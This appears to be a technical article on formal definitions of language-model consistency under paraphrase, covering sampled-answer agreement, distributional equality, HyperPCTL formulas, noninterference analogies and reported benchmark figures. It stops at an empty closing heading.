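# Two definitions of consistency for language models: agreement between sampled outputs and equality of output distributions

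## Language models as random processes, and properties that compare several runs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People who ask such a model questions expect its answers to depend on what a question means, not on its wording. Researchers usually call this requirement consistency, and it has at least two precise definitions. Under one, a model is consistent when an answer sampled for a question agrees with an answer sampled for a paraphrase of it. Under the other, each answer must have the same probability for the question as for its paraphrase. The definitions differ because a language model's output is partly random, so both rely on a description of that randomness.

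### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines a model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. To produce a response, software applies this function to the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats this with the longer string. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

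A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. The network gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take a vocabulary of two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. At $T=0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.12, and at $T=2$ they are 0.62 and 0.38. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score.

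Greedy decoding takes that top token at every step. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) writes it as a repeated arg max over the vocabulary. In theory this removes all randomness, though deployed systems do not always give the same output for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Greedy decoding also commits the response to its early tokens. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) describes how one wrong token near the start of a chain of reasoning can lock in a wrong final answer.

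The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

For a fixed model and settings, the prompt $x$ determines a probability for every possible response. These probabilities form the prompt's output distribution, and a user who submits the prompt once sees one sample from it. For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.8 as the first token, a full stop has probability 0.5 after it, and the end token then follows with certainty, the response "Yes." has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

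### Runs and answer classes

A trace is one complete run of the model, from the prompt to the end token. Two long traces for the same prompt almost never match word for word. Suppose a response is 100 tokens long and fairly predictable, so that the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each step. The most likely response then has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and two independent runs produce identical strings with at most this probability. If consistency required identical strings, nearly every model would be inconsistent on nearly every open-ended question because of differences that don't matter.

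What people mean is that the answers are the same. So they sort responses into answer classes, groups that count as one answer: "Yes.", "Yes, it is" and "That's right" all go into the class "Yes". Formally this is a function $c$ from responses to a short list of answers, and the probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over its members,

$$P_x(a) = \sum_{y\,:\,c(y)=a} P(y \mid x).$$

Grouping outputs by meaning can change which answer is most probable. If the first token is "No" with probability 0.40, "Yes" with 0.35 and "Correct" with 0.25, greedy decoding outputs "No", while sampling gives an affirmative answer 60% of the time.

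Grouping responses into classes requires written rules. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives rules for a machine judge that compares a full sentence with the text of a multiple-choice option. The judge must ignore punctuation, capitalization and grammatical form, must not use outside knowledge, and must reject a sentence that adds uncertainty or an incompatible meaning. Comparing each response with a fixed list of options also avoids the inconsistent matches that can occur when a judge only compares responses with one another. Such a judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and then its matches do not divide the responses into classes.

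*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) estimated answer distributions for prompts whose most common answer was the album *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Merging variant spellings and phrasings under one name changed the number of distinct answers counted, which changed the measured diversity and other statistics. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how answers were grouped.

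### Which prompts count as paraphrases

The other judgement is which prompts mean the same thing. A paraphrase relation is the set of prompt pairs chosen as having the same meaning, and no formula determines which pairs belong in it. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency* calls two strings semantically equivalent when they can be interchanged without changing the meaning, but notes that the precise definition varies by task.

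Researchers often use other models to rewrite questions and check the results. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 benchmark questions once, under instructions to keep the numbers, the setting and the order of the options. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then judged each original and its rewrite without seeing each other's verdicts, and 262 pairs passed. The researchers inspected 50 rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning. Even if they chose those 50 at random, a few per cent of the remaining pairs could still differ in meaning.

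Some rewordings are harder to classify as paraphrases. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, altered yes/no questions by swapping in synonyms or antonyms, adding phrases that seek agreement, and strengthening those phrases. An antonym swap with no other change reverses the answer, so a consistent model has to switch from "Yes" to "No", and any comparison should match "Yes" on one prompt with "No" on the other. Adding "don't you agree?" keeps the literal question the same but signals the answer the speaker hopes for. Whether to include this change in the paraphrase relation depends on whether one wants the model to react to that signal.

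Once the relation is chosen, a requirement can apply to every pair in it or to the average pair. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses both forms. Its invariance principle requires a model's decision to stay the same under every permitted change to irrelevant features, such as a name or phrasing. Its flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changed. The paper reports a baseline flip rate of about 5%, measured at a temperature below 0.1 on 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym.

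Requiring every pair to agree is much stricter than allowing 5% disagreement on average. If each of ten rewordings flipped the answer independently with probability 0.05, only about 60% of questions would keep the same answer across all ten. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a similarly strict measure, "reliable accuracy", which credits a model only when it answers every paraphrase of a question correctly. The paper also reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, paraphrasing moved the overall share of each of three answer labels by at most 3.1 percentage points in seven models. Many individual answers could have flipped in opposite directions without changing these totals much.

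The average form also requires a choice of weights. Most benchmarks weight their listed pairs equally, so the average may not reflect the wordings that users type.

### Properties that no single run can violate

Computer scientists who verify programs have long separated requirements on one run from requirements on several. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, or records of single runs, and a system satisfies it when all of its traces are in the set. For example, one slow run refutes "every request gets a response within 10 milliseconds". The blog post *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* contrasts this with "the average response time is under 10 milliseconds", which one slow run does not refute because it may be an outlier.

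Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a requirement that applies to a set of runs taken together. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

Consistency is also a hyperproperty. A single response of "Yes" to one prompt neither satisfies nor violates it, because a conflict requires at least two responses. Consistency closely resembles noninterference, a requirement from computer security. In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) state noninterference as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs. If a question's meaning is treated as the public input and its wording as the secret input, noninterference requires that questions with the same meaning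 get the same answer, however they are worded.

Taken literally, that demand is too strong for a language model. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every response is possible for every prompt. Some pair of runs will then disagree, however rarely. Ahmadian and Torfah make the same point about ordinary software, noting that even a password checker violates strict noninterference because it reveals whether a guess was right. We can instead measure how probable a disagreement is, or how much the probabilities of the outputs differ.

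### Text generation as a Markov chain

Logics that can express such questions usually describe a system as a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each state next. These probabilities sum to 1 and depend only on the current state.

Text generation fits if the state is the entire text so far:

- The prompt is the starting state.
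- Each step appends one token, with the probability that the model gives it.
- A finished text moves to itself with probability 1, so that every run goes on for ever, as the logics require, without changing.

The state contains all earlier tokens, so the next token depends only on the current state. A length limit keeps the number of states finite. The output distribution of a prompt is the probability distribution over the finished texts that a run from that prompt can produce.

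Even a finite chain can be too large to handle, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion continuations of just two tokens. LLMchecker, a tool by Gross and colleagues, shrinks the chain by keeping only the most likely next tokens, up to a chosen number and a chosen total probability, and merging the others into one dead-end state. With at most 15 tokens per step and a total probability of 0.8, the chain for Mistral-7B covering five tokens after "The player won because" still had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The smaller chain can also omit much of the model's behavior, because keeping 0.8 of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as $0.8^5$, or about a third, of the total probability of all runs inside the chain.

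The tool did detect an effect of wording. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability that the continuation leaned towards male terms changed considerably, and it was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". These words arguably differ in meaning, so whether the prompts count as paraphrases is again a matter of judgement.

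### Probabilities over several independent runs

LLMchecker uses PCTL, an older logic whose probability operator concerns one run at a time. It gives the probability that a run from the current state reaches a state of a given kind. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends PCTL to several runs. A HyperPCTL formula can begin "for all starting states $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$", which for a language model means "for all prompts". To follow two runs at once, the logic pairs the chain with a copy of itself. Each state of the paired chain is a pair of states, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the two separate probabilities, which makes the runs independent.

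Formulas can also compare probabilities. In one of Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's examples, a run from one starting state reaches a marked state with probability $0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, and a run from another starting state does so with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. A formula that requires the two probabilities to be equal therefore holds, although the routes differ.

HyperPCTL\*, from Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, names the runs themselves. The expression

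$$\mathbb{P}^{(\pi_1,\pi_2)}(\varphi)$$

stands for the probability that two independently drawn runs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ stand in the relation $\varphi$. With a single run in the superscript it reduces to the familiar one-run question. Wang and colleagues illustrate the operator on a small chain by asking whether two runs both begin in a state with one label and later reach a state with another label at the same moment. The probability is 1/4, so the claim that it exceeds 1/6 is true. The relation concerns the pair: each run might reach the second label at some point without the two ever doing so together.

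The quantifier or measure in front of the operator determines whether a formula concerns every pair or the average pair. In HyperPCTL, "for all" means that every pair of starting states must satisfy the property. The logic of Ahmadian and Torfah replaces such all-or-nothing quantifiers with measures, so a formula can take a maximum or an expected value over runs, and can nest one inside the other.

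Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a question with probability 0.870, and with probability 0.948 after a trivial change in wording. In the Markov chain, the two wordings are two starting states, and the numbers are the probabilities that a run from each state ends in the answer class "Yes".

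## Consistency as agreement between sampled outputs

With greedy decoding, the model in this example answers "Yes" to both wordings, assuming that "Yes" and "No" are single tokens, because "Yes" is the more probable token each time. That makes it consistent on this pair of prompts under a definition that *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* describes as the common one in past literature. A model is consistent if

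$$p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; g(p) \sim g(q) \qquad \text{for all prompts } p \text{ and } q,$$

where $g(p)$ is the greedy output for prompt $p$ and $\sim$ means "has the same meaning as". The paper credits earlier work for this definition, including *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021).

The symbol $\sim$ means that two prompts are paraphrases of each other, or that two outputs belong to the same answer class. The paper assumes that $\sim$ is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is a strong assumption for prompts. Rewording a question twenty times, with a tiny shift of meaning each time, may produce a different question, but the definition still requires the same answer to the first and last versions.

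### From one run per prompt to many

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has, at least in theory, exactly one run. The definition therefore compares two runs, and a violation is a pair of equivalent prompts with conflicting outputs. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC. ABC is the wrong network, but the model would have been consistent if it had answered ABC both times.

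A model that samples its outputs can respond to the same prompt in many ways, so the definition has to state which responses must agree. The most direct extension keeps the words "for all" and requires every response that the model could give to one prompt to agree with every response that it could give to the other. The running example fails because the model could answer "Yes" to one wording and "No" to the other. A model that answered "Yes" with probability 0.999999 for one wording and 1 for the other would also fail. Only one pair of responses in a million would disagree, but, as with strict noninterference, one possible conflict is enough. A model passes only if all its possible responses to both prompts fall in the same answer class, so its answer must be deterministic, though its phrasing can vary.

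The result can also depend on a software setting, even when the network is the same. In nucleus sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With a share of 0.9, the software keeps only "Yes" for the reworded prompt, where its probability is 0.948, but keeps both answers for the original prompt, where the probability of "Yes" is 0.870. The outputs can therefore still disagree. With a share of 0.85, the software keeps only "Yes" for both prompts, so every pair agrees.

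### Agreement with high probability

A more useful requirement tolerates rare disagreements. Let $A$ be the answer class of a response sampled for prompt $x$, and $A'$ the answer class of a response sampled independently for its paraphrase $x'$. For a chosen tolerance $\delta$, the model is consistent on this pair if

$$P(A = A') = \sum_a P_x(a)\,P_{x'}(a) \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

The sum is the pair agreement. For each answer class it takes the probability that both responses land there, and then it adds these up. In the running example it is

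$$0.870 \times 0.948 + 0.130 \times 0.052 \approx 0.825 + 0.007 = 0.832 .$$

The model passes at $\delta = 0.2$ and fails at $\delta = 0.1$. About one pair in six disagrees, and in nearly three quarters of these disagreements the model answers "No" to the original wording and "Yes" to the new one. If someone asked ten independent questions like this one, each in both wordings, the chance of seeing no contradiction would be about 16%.

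HyperPCTL\* can express this requirement directly, with one run starting from each prompt.

### Agreement with an answer already received

Pair agreement averages over everything that the model might have answered first. A user who already has an answer may care about something narrower, namely how likely the model is to confirm that answer when asked again in other words. In the running example this depends heavily on which answer the user got:

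| Wording asked first | First answer | Probability of this answer | Probability that the other wording gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.870 | 0.948 |
| Original | No | 0.130 | 0.052 |
| Reworded | Yes | 0.948 | 0.870 |
| Reworded | No | 0.052 | 0.130 |

When the model answers "No" to the original question, its answer to the other wording will contradict that "No" about 95% of the time, which the figure of 0.832 does not show.

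Wang and colleagues built HyperPCTL\* so that one probability can sit inside another, which is what this case needs. Their general pattern fixes one run, asks whether a second random run stands in some relation to it with more than a given probability, and then asks how often that is true of the run that was fixed. Applied to answers, it becomes

$$P_{A}\Big( P_{A'}\big(A' = A\big) \ge c_1 \Big) \ge c_2 ,$$

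where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are thresholds between 0 and 1. In words, with probability at least $c_2$ the first answer is one that a second sample will match with probability at least $c_1$.

Suppose $c_1 = 0.9$ and $c_2 = 0.85$, and the original wording is asked first. A "Yes" meets the $c_1$ threshold because a second sample matches it with probability 0.948, but a "No" does not. "Yes" comes up with probability 0.870, which is above $c_2$, so the requirement holds. It would fail if $c_2$ were 0.9. It also fails at the original thresholds if the reworded question comes first, because a second sample then matches a "Yes" with probability only 0.870, which is below $c_1$. The order of the questions can therefore change whether the nested requirement holds, although it doesn't affect pair agreement.

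When $c_1$ is above one half, at most one answer class can have probability at least $c_1$ for the second prompt, because the class probabilities sum to 1. The nested form then requires a single answer to have probability at least $c_1$ for the second prompt and at least $c_2$ for the first. If both thresholds equal the same number $c$, the order of the prompts no longer matters, and the running example passes for every $c$ up to 0.870.

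The nested and averaged forms also bound each other. If the nested form holds, pair agreement is at least $c_1 c_2$, because with probability $c_2$ the first answer is one that the second sample matches with probability $c_1$. Conversely, if pair agreement is $1-\delta$, the probability of contradiction averages $\delta$ over first answers. At most a share $\delta/t$ of first answers can then have a probability of contradiction of $t$ or more, since otherwise the average would exceed $\delta$. For example, a pair agreement of 0.99 guarantees that at least 90% of first answers have more than a 90% chance of a match.

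### Judging whether two responses agree

These formulas assume that someone can tell when two responses give the same answer. The simplest test, exact match, compares the strings. It works when the answer is one word from a fixed list, but Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, note that it would score "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" as inconsistent. They replace exact match with any function $s$ that scores how well two outputs agree. For outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to $n$ paraphrases, consistency is the average over all pairs:

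$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} s(y_i, y_j).$$

Elazar and colleagues used this measure with exact match as $s$. If the model answers "Yes" to four of five paraphrases and "No" to the other, six of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.6. When the outputs are independent samples, the score's expected value is the average pair agreement of the $n$ prompts.

Embedding similarity is a common choice for $s$. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and two responses agree if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. This relation is not transitive. For example, if three vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, neighbours have a similarity of about 0.87 and agree, but the outer two have a similarity of 0.5 and don't. The three responses therefore can't be divided into answer classes that match these results. A similar example exists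 for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, because two angles small enough for agreement can add up to one that is too large.

Entailment models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Entailment can hold in only one direction, as "the meeting is on Tuesday at noon" entails "the meeting is on Tuesday" but not the reverse. Requiring it in both directions is close to requiring that the sentences mean the same thing. A looser test requires only that two answers not contradict each other. Elazar and colleagues define consistency this way and note that a city and its country are not contradictory answers to where a person was born, but in their measurements they expect the same answer each time.

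The looser test can pass a model that contradicts itself. "Paris" is compatible with "France", and "France" with "Lyon", but a person cannot have been born in both Paris and Lyon. Suppose a model answers one wording with "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, and always answers the paraphrase with "France". Every possible pair of responses to the two prompts passes the test, so the model satisfies even the strictest form of agreement, yet two responses to the first prompt contradict each other half the time. The nested form also cannot be read as one dominant answer here, because that reading relied on answer classes.

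Raj and colleagues also tried clustering the outputs by pairwise equivalence and computing the entropy of the clusters, which is zero when all outputs fall in one cluster and grows as they spread across more clusters. For the three vectors above, the result depends on the clustering rule. If outputs linked by a chain of equivalent pairs share a cluster, all three end up together and the entropy is 0. If every pair in a cluster must be equivalent, the middle output can join only one of the others, and the entropy is about 0.92 bits. The pairwise average is two thirds under either rule.

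Asking another language model to judge is more flexible, because the judge can be given the question as well as the answers. Raj and colleagues first use a prompt to condense each long answer to one or two words, then have an auxiliary model judge pairs of these short answers. The judge's errors change the measured agreement. If the true agreement is 0.832 and the judge misses 5% of real matches and accepts 2% of mismatches, the measured figure is about 0.794. To check their scores, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent, and they report that their measure aligned closely with the volunteers' labels.

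Another approach is to turn the comparison into a multiple-choice question. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* did this for prompts that ask a model to predict its own continuation of a text. The options were the model's own greedy continuation, those of three other models and the text's actual continuation. The three smaller GPT-3 models picked their own continuation at about the 20% chance rate. The largest, davinci-003, picked its own 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia passages and 30% to 37% on everyday dialogue.

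This removes the need for a judge, but a model that writes out an equivalent phrase instead of the right letter gets no credit, so the paper treats its figures as lower bounds. The task is also harder than answering a paraphrase because the model has to predict its own output. A low score may therefore reflect poor self-prediction more than sensitivity to wording.

### Measured agreement

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some authors define the term to suit their own study, and others leave it undefined. Experiments typically either vary the prompt or sample repeatedly from one prompt, and usually average a similarity score over pairs of outputs.

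Elazar and colleagues established much of this approach with models that fill in a blank in a sentence, such as BERT. They compiled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the relation between a television show and its first network, with about nine interchangeable patterns per relation. Graduate students who checked a sample of 156 paraphrases agreed with the designers on 95.5% of them. The researchers filled the patterns with facts from a large database, took the model's top-ranked answer from a list of possible ones, and measured the share of pattern pairs whose answers matched. They left out seven relations that allow several right answers, such as "shares a border with", because two different answers can both be true.

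The best model, BERT-large, was consistent on 61.1% of pairs, with 92% for capitals and 44% for ownership. These figures are higher than free completion would give, because the restricted list of answers made the task easier. BERT-large gave the correct answer for 48.1% of the facts in a standard phrasing, but was correct on every pattern for only 29.5%.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues also trained a model for consistency. They wanted identical top answers for paraphrases, but a top answer changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. They instead penalized differences between the two prompts' whole probability distributions over answers. Training on three relations raised consistency on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy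 from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training that went alongside the penalty, consistency reached 80.8% and accuracy fell to 16.9%.

Raj and colleagues moved from single words to free text, with questions from TruthfulQA. A model rewrote each question in four ways, using synonyms, different word forms, a new sentence structure or different conjunctions. The models under test then answered by nucleus sampling. In a second condition the question stayed the same and only the temperature varied. With a paraphrase detector as judge, the scores, out of 100, were:

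| Model | Across paraphrases | Across temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 82.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 | 62.1 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 | 55.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20.7 | 23.6 |

The right-hand column shows that even text-davinci-003 did not always give the same answer to an unchanged question, so wording can't explain the whole gap between 53.9 and 100. Subtracting one column from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because the second condition used a wide range of temperatures. Novikova and colleagues warn that high temperatures can exaggerate inconsistency by forcing a model to output tokens it would normally avoid.

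The two experiments also differ on how accuracy relates to consistency. Elazar and colleagues found strong correlations between them, from 67% to 82% depending on the model, while Raj and colleagues concluded that they are independent. TruthfulQA may explain part of this difference, because a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

Raj and colleagues then gave each model its own earlier answers as a list of options, plus "don't know", and had it choose the one that seemed most correct. This raised consistency up to sevenfold in models trained to follow instructions. Some of that gain may come from the short list, since the model now chose from the same few options for every paraphrase.

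Newer models still change their answers when instructions are reworded, though how much depends on the measure. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) labels work tasks by their exposure to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three new versions of the instructions, changing the phrasing and section order but keeping the definitions and numeric thresholds. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite then relabelled 1,000 tasks. Its label, exposed or not exposed, matched the original for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks under the three versions. On a finer scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. "Within one step" is also not transitive, since levels 1 and 3 are each one step from level 2 but two steps from each other.

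Measured consistency is much lower when a model must give the same answer to every wording in a set. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, which can decide legal cases, using several question formats. The judgement was the same for every format in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model. Some formats added a negation, so not all were plain paraphrases, but the criterion is strict even without negation. A model that gives one judgement for eight wordings and the opposite for a ninth fails, although it agrees on 28 of the 36 pairs (78%). *Same Question, Different Answers* measures this kind of failure as the share of paraphrase sets that receive at least two different labels, whether or not any label is correct.

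A response can also fall outside every expected answer class. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, took 150 queries of four types, wrote five variants of each that kept the content, and ran five small language models from 2025 on them at temperature zero. When a query asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often switched to conversational prose on its variants. Only about 22% of the responses contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted this better than the choice of model. Since the two shares add up to 100%, responses that named a wrong label were either very rare or counted in the larger share.

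With such a result, measuring agreement requires deciding whether two responses without a label agree. If the shares are accurate and each variant of a query loses the label independently, at a rate that depends on the query, then at least 66% of pairs of variants agree when "no label" counts as its own answer class. Under the same assumptions, at most 22% agree when responses without a label count as agreeing with nothing. Liu and Meng recommend that reliability tests measure whether a model follows the requested format separately from whether its answer is right.

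## Consistency as equality of output distributions

Pair agreement measures how often two sampled answers match. The second definition sets individual answers aside and compares the probabilities behind them. A model satisfies distributional equality if, for every pair of prompts $x$ and $x'$ in the paraphrase relation,

$$P_x(a) = P_{x'}(a) \qquad \text{for every answer class } a .$$

A model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 to both wordings of a question meets this requirement. The model in the running example fails it because 0.870 and 0.948 differ. A conflict between two responses does not prove a violation, since a model with equal distributions will also sometimes answer "Yes" to one wording and "No" to the other. Detecting a violation requires either the token probabilities or many responses to each prompt.

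### Probabilistic noninterference

Computer security researchers arrived at the same requirement while studying programs that handle private data. Volpano and Smith (1999), in *Probabilistic noninterference in a concurrent language*, started from a type system, a set of rules that software can check before a program runs. Their rules guaranteed that a secret could not change which public outputs were possible. But if a random scheduler decides which part of a program runs next, a program that obeys the rules can still leak the secret, because the secret can change how probable each output is.

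Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour describe a classic example with two threads, which are parts of a program that take turns. One thread counts a secret number $h$ down to zero and then sets a public variable $l$ to 2. The other sets $l$ to 1. At every step the scheduler picks one of the unfinished threads with equal probability, and an observer sees the final value of $l$.

That value is 1 only if the scheduler runs every step of the first thread before it picks the second. With $h=0$ the first thread has two steps, a test and an assignment, so this happens with probability 1/4. Each additional unit of $h$ adds a test and a subtraction. With $h=5$ there are 12 steps, and the probability falls to $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1/4096. Both outputs are possible for every $h$, so the program passes a rule that considers only which outputs are possible. But an observer who sees a 1 still learns a lot about $h$, since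 that output is 1,024 times as probable for $h=0$ as for $h=5$.

To prevent such timing leaks, an earlier type system banned private variables from the conditions of while loops. Smith calls this restriction severe in *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow*. These rules are meant to ensure probabilistic noninterference, which requires every public output to have the same probability whatever the secret.

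If the wording of a question is again the secret and the answer class is the public output, a "No" in the running example is 2.5 times as probable under the original wording as under the other, so it is weak evidence about which wording the user typed. A hundred answers would usually be enough to identify the wording, because about 13 would be "No" under the original and about 5 under the other. If the two output distributions were equal, the answers would give no evidence about the wording, however many were sampled.

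HyperPCTL expresses the requirement with quantifiers over two starting states. Let $m$ label all the prompts that have one particular meaning. The formula is

$$\forall\sigma.\,\forall\sigma'.\;\big(m_\sigma \wedge m_{\sigma'}\big) \Rightarrow \bigwedge_{a}\Big(\mathbb{P}(\Diamond a_\sigma) = \mathbb{P}(\Diamond a_{\sigma'})\Big).$$

$\Diamond a_\sigma$ means that a run from $\sigma$ eventually reaches a finished text in class $a$. The part before the arrow limits the two starting states to prompts with meaning $m$, and the large $\wedge$ requires the equality to hold for every class. If the paraphrase relation is not transitive, each pair of prompts needs its own label, instead of one label per meaning.

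*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah) uses a formula of this form to require that a program terminates with the same probability from every initial state, so that an observer cannot learn a secret in the initial state from the probability of termination. The formula covers only termination, and the secret could still affect what the program prints. Checking a language model with several answer classes therefore requires comparing the probability of each class, or of all but one, since the probabilities sum to 1.

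Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's own formula for probabilistic noninterference is stricter because it compares the probabilities of the next observable step at every point along two runs. A language model could hardly meet this requirement. Even if two runs start from the same prompt, their next-token probabilities will usually differ once one has begun with "Yes" and the other with "No".

All these formulas assume that the prompt is fixed before the run starts. In a conversation, the user chooses new wording at every turn, and a Markov chain cannot represent these choices. The logic of Dimitrova and colleagues adds quantifiers over schedulers, which here are rules that determine every choice made outside the model. One could use these quantifiers to require that any two users who make the same points in different words get the same answer probabilities throughout the conversation.

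### How grouping weakens the requirement

If two wordings give every string the same probability, they also give every answer class the same probability, because the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings. Equality over classes does not guarantee equality over strings. Suppose one wording produces "Yes." with probability 0.5, "Yes, it is." with 0.3 and "No." with 0.2, while another produces them with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The two "Yes" strings have different probabilities under the two wordings, but the "Yes" class has probability 0.8 under both, so the model satisfies distributional equality over answer classes.

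Merging classes can make the requirement easier to meet, but never harder. Suppose the classes "Yes", "No" and "Unsure" have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one wording and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for the other. The distributions differ, but they become equal if "No" and "Unsure" are merged. If all responses are merged into a single class, every model meets the requirement.

The definition also depends more on classes than agreement does, because a pairwise judge can score agreement without classes, but the probabilities $P_x(a)$ can't be defined without them.

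### Approximate equality

Real models rarely satisfy exact equality, because any change to a prompt changes the network's input, which almost always changes the scores it computes. A practical definition therefore allows a small difference between the distributions, which can be measured in several ways.

The simplest sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for each answer class:

$$|P_x(a) - P_{x'}(a)| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } a .$$

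Wang and colleagues define approximate noninterference in this way. For a program with a secret bit and a public bit, they require the probability of output 0 to be nearly equal under both secrets, and separately require the same for output 1. In their formulas, each run draws its own secret at random, and a run with the other secret satisfies the condition automatically. When both secrets have probability one half, the two sides of the formula therefore differ by only half the real gap. If software chose between the two wordings of the running example by a coin flip, the gap of 0.078 would appear as 0.039, which is within a tolerance of 0.05.

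The second measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$d(P_x, P_{x'}) = \max_{S}\,|P_x(S) - P_{x'}(S)| = \tfrac12\sum_a |P_x(a) - P_{x'}(a)| ,$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of answer classes. The two expressions are equal because the largest gap comes from the set of all classes that are more probable under $x$. Since both distributions sum to 1, the total excess on those classes equals the total shortfall on the rest, so each is half of the sum. The distance is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answer.

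The distance $d$ also determines how well an observer can guess the wording from a single answer. If both wordings are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right with probability $\frac12 + \frac12 d$. In the running example that is 0.539, barely better than a coin flip. Answers to the two prompts can agree with probability at most $1-d$.

With two answer classes, a tolerance on each class is equivalent to a bound on total variation distance, because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" always change by the same amount. With many classes, the total variation distance can be large even when each class's probability changes very little. Suppose a model is asked to pick a whole number from 1 to 200. Under one wording it picks uniformly from 1 to 100, and under the other uniformly from 101 to 200. No single number's probability changes by more than 0.01, so the model satisfies the per-class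 tolerance with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But the total variation distance is 1, since the two wordings never produce the same number, and the probability that the number is above 100 goes from 0 to 1.

A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ on each of $k$ classes guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most $k\varepsilon/2$. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 with 200 classes, the tolerance per class would have to be 0.0005. Applying the tolerance to every event, or set of classes, is the same as bounding the total variation distance. HyperPCTL can express this bound because it allows subtraction of probabilities, but a formula built this way needs a comparison for each set of classes, and ten classes have 1,024 sets.

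Neither measure is very sensitive to rare answers. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, total variation distance may change by only about 0.001. Differential privacy, a requirement for databases that Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic can also express, limits such changes by bounding the ratio between the two probabilities of every event. In the running example, the ratio is about 1.09 for "Yes" but 2.5 for "No".

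Tolerances also add up over successive rewordings. If prompts A and B have the same output distribution, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. But if each of ten rewordings may shift the distribution by 0.05, the first and last prompts can differ by as much as 0.5.

### The RA Fisher prompts

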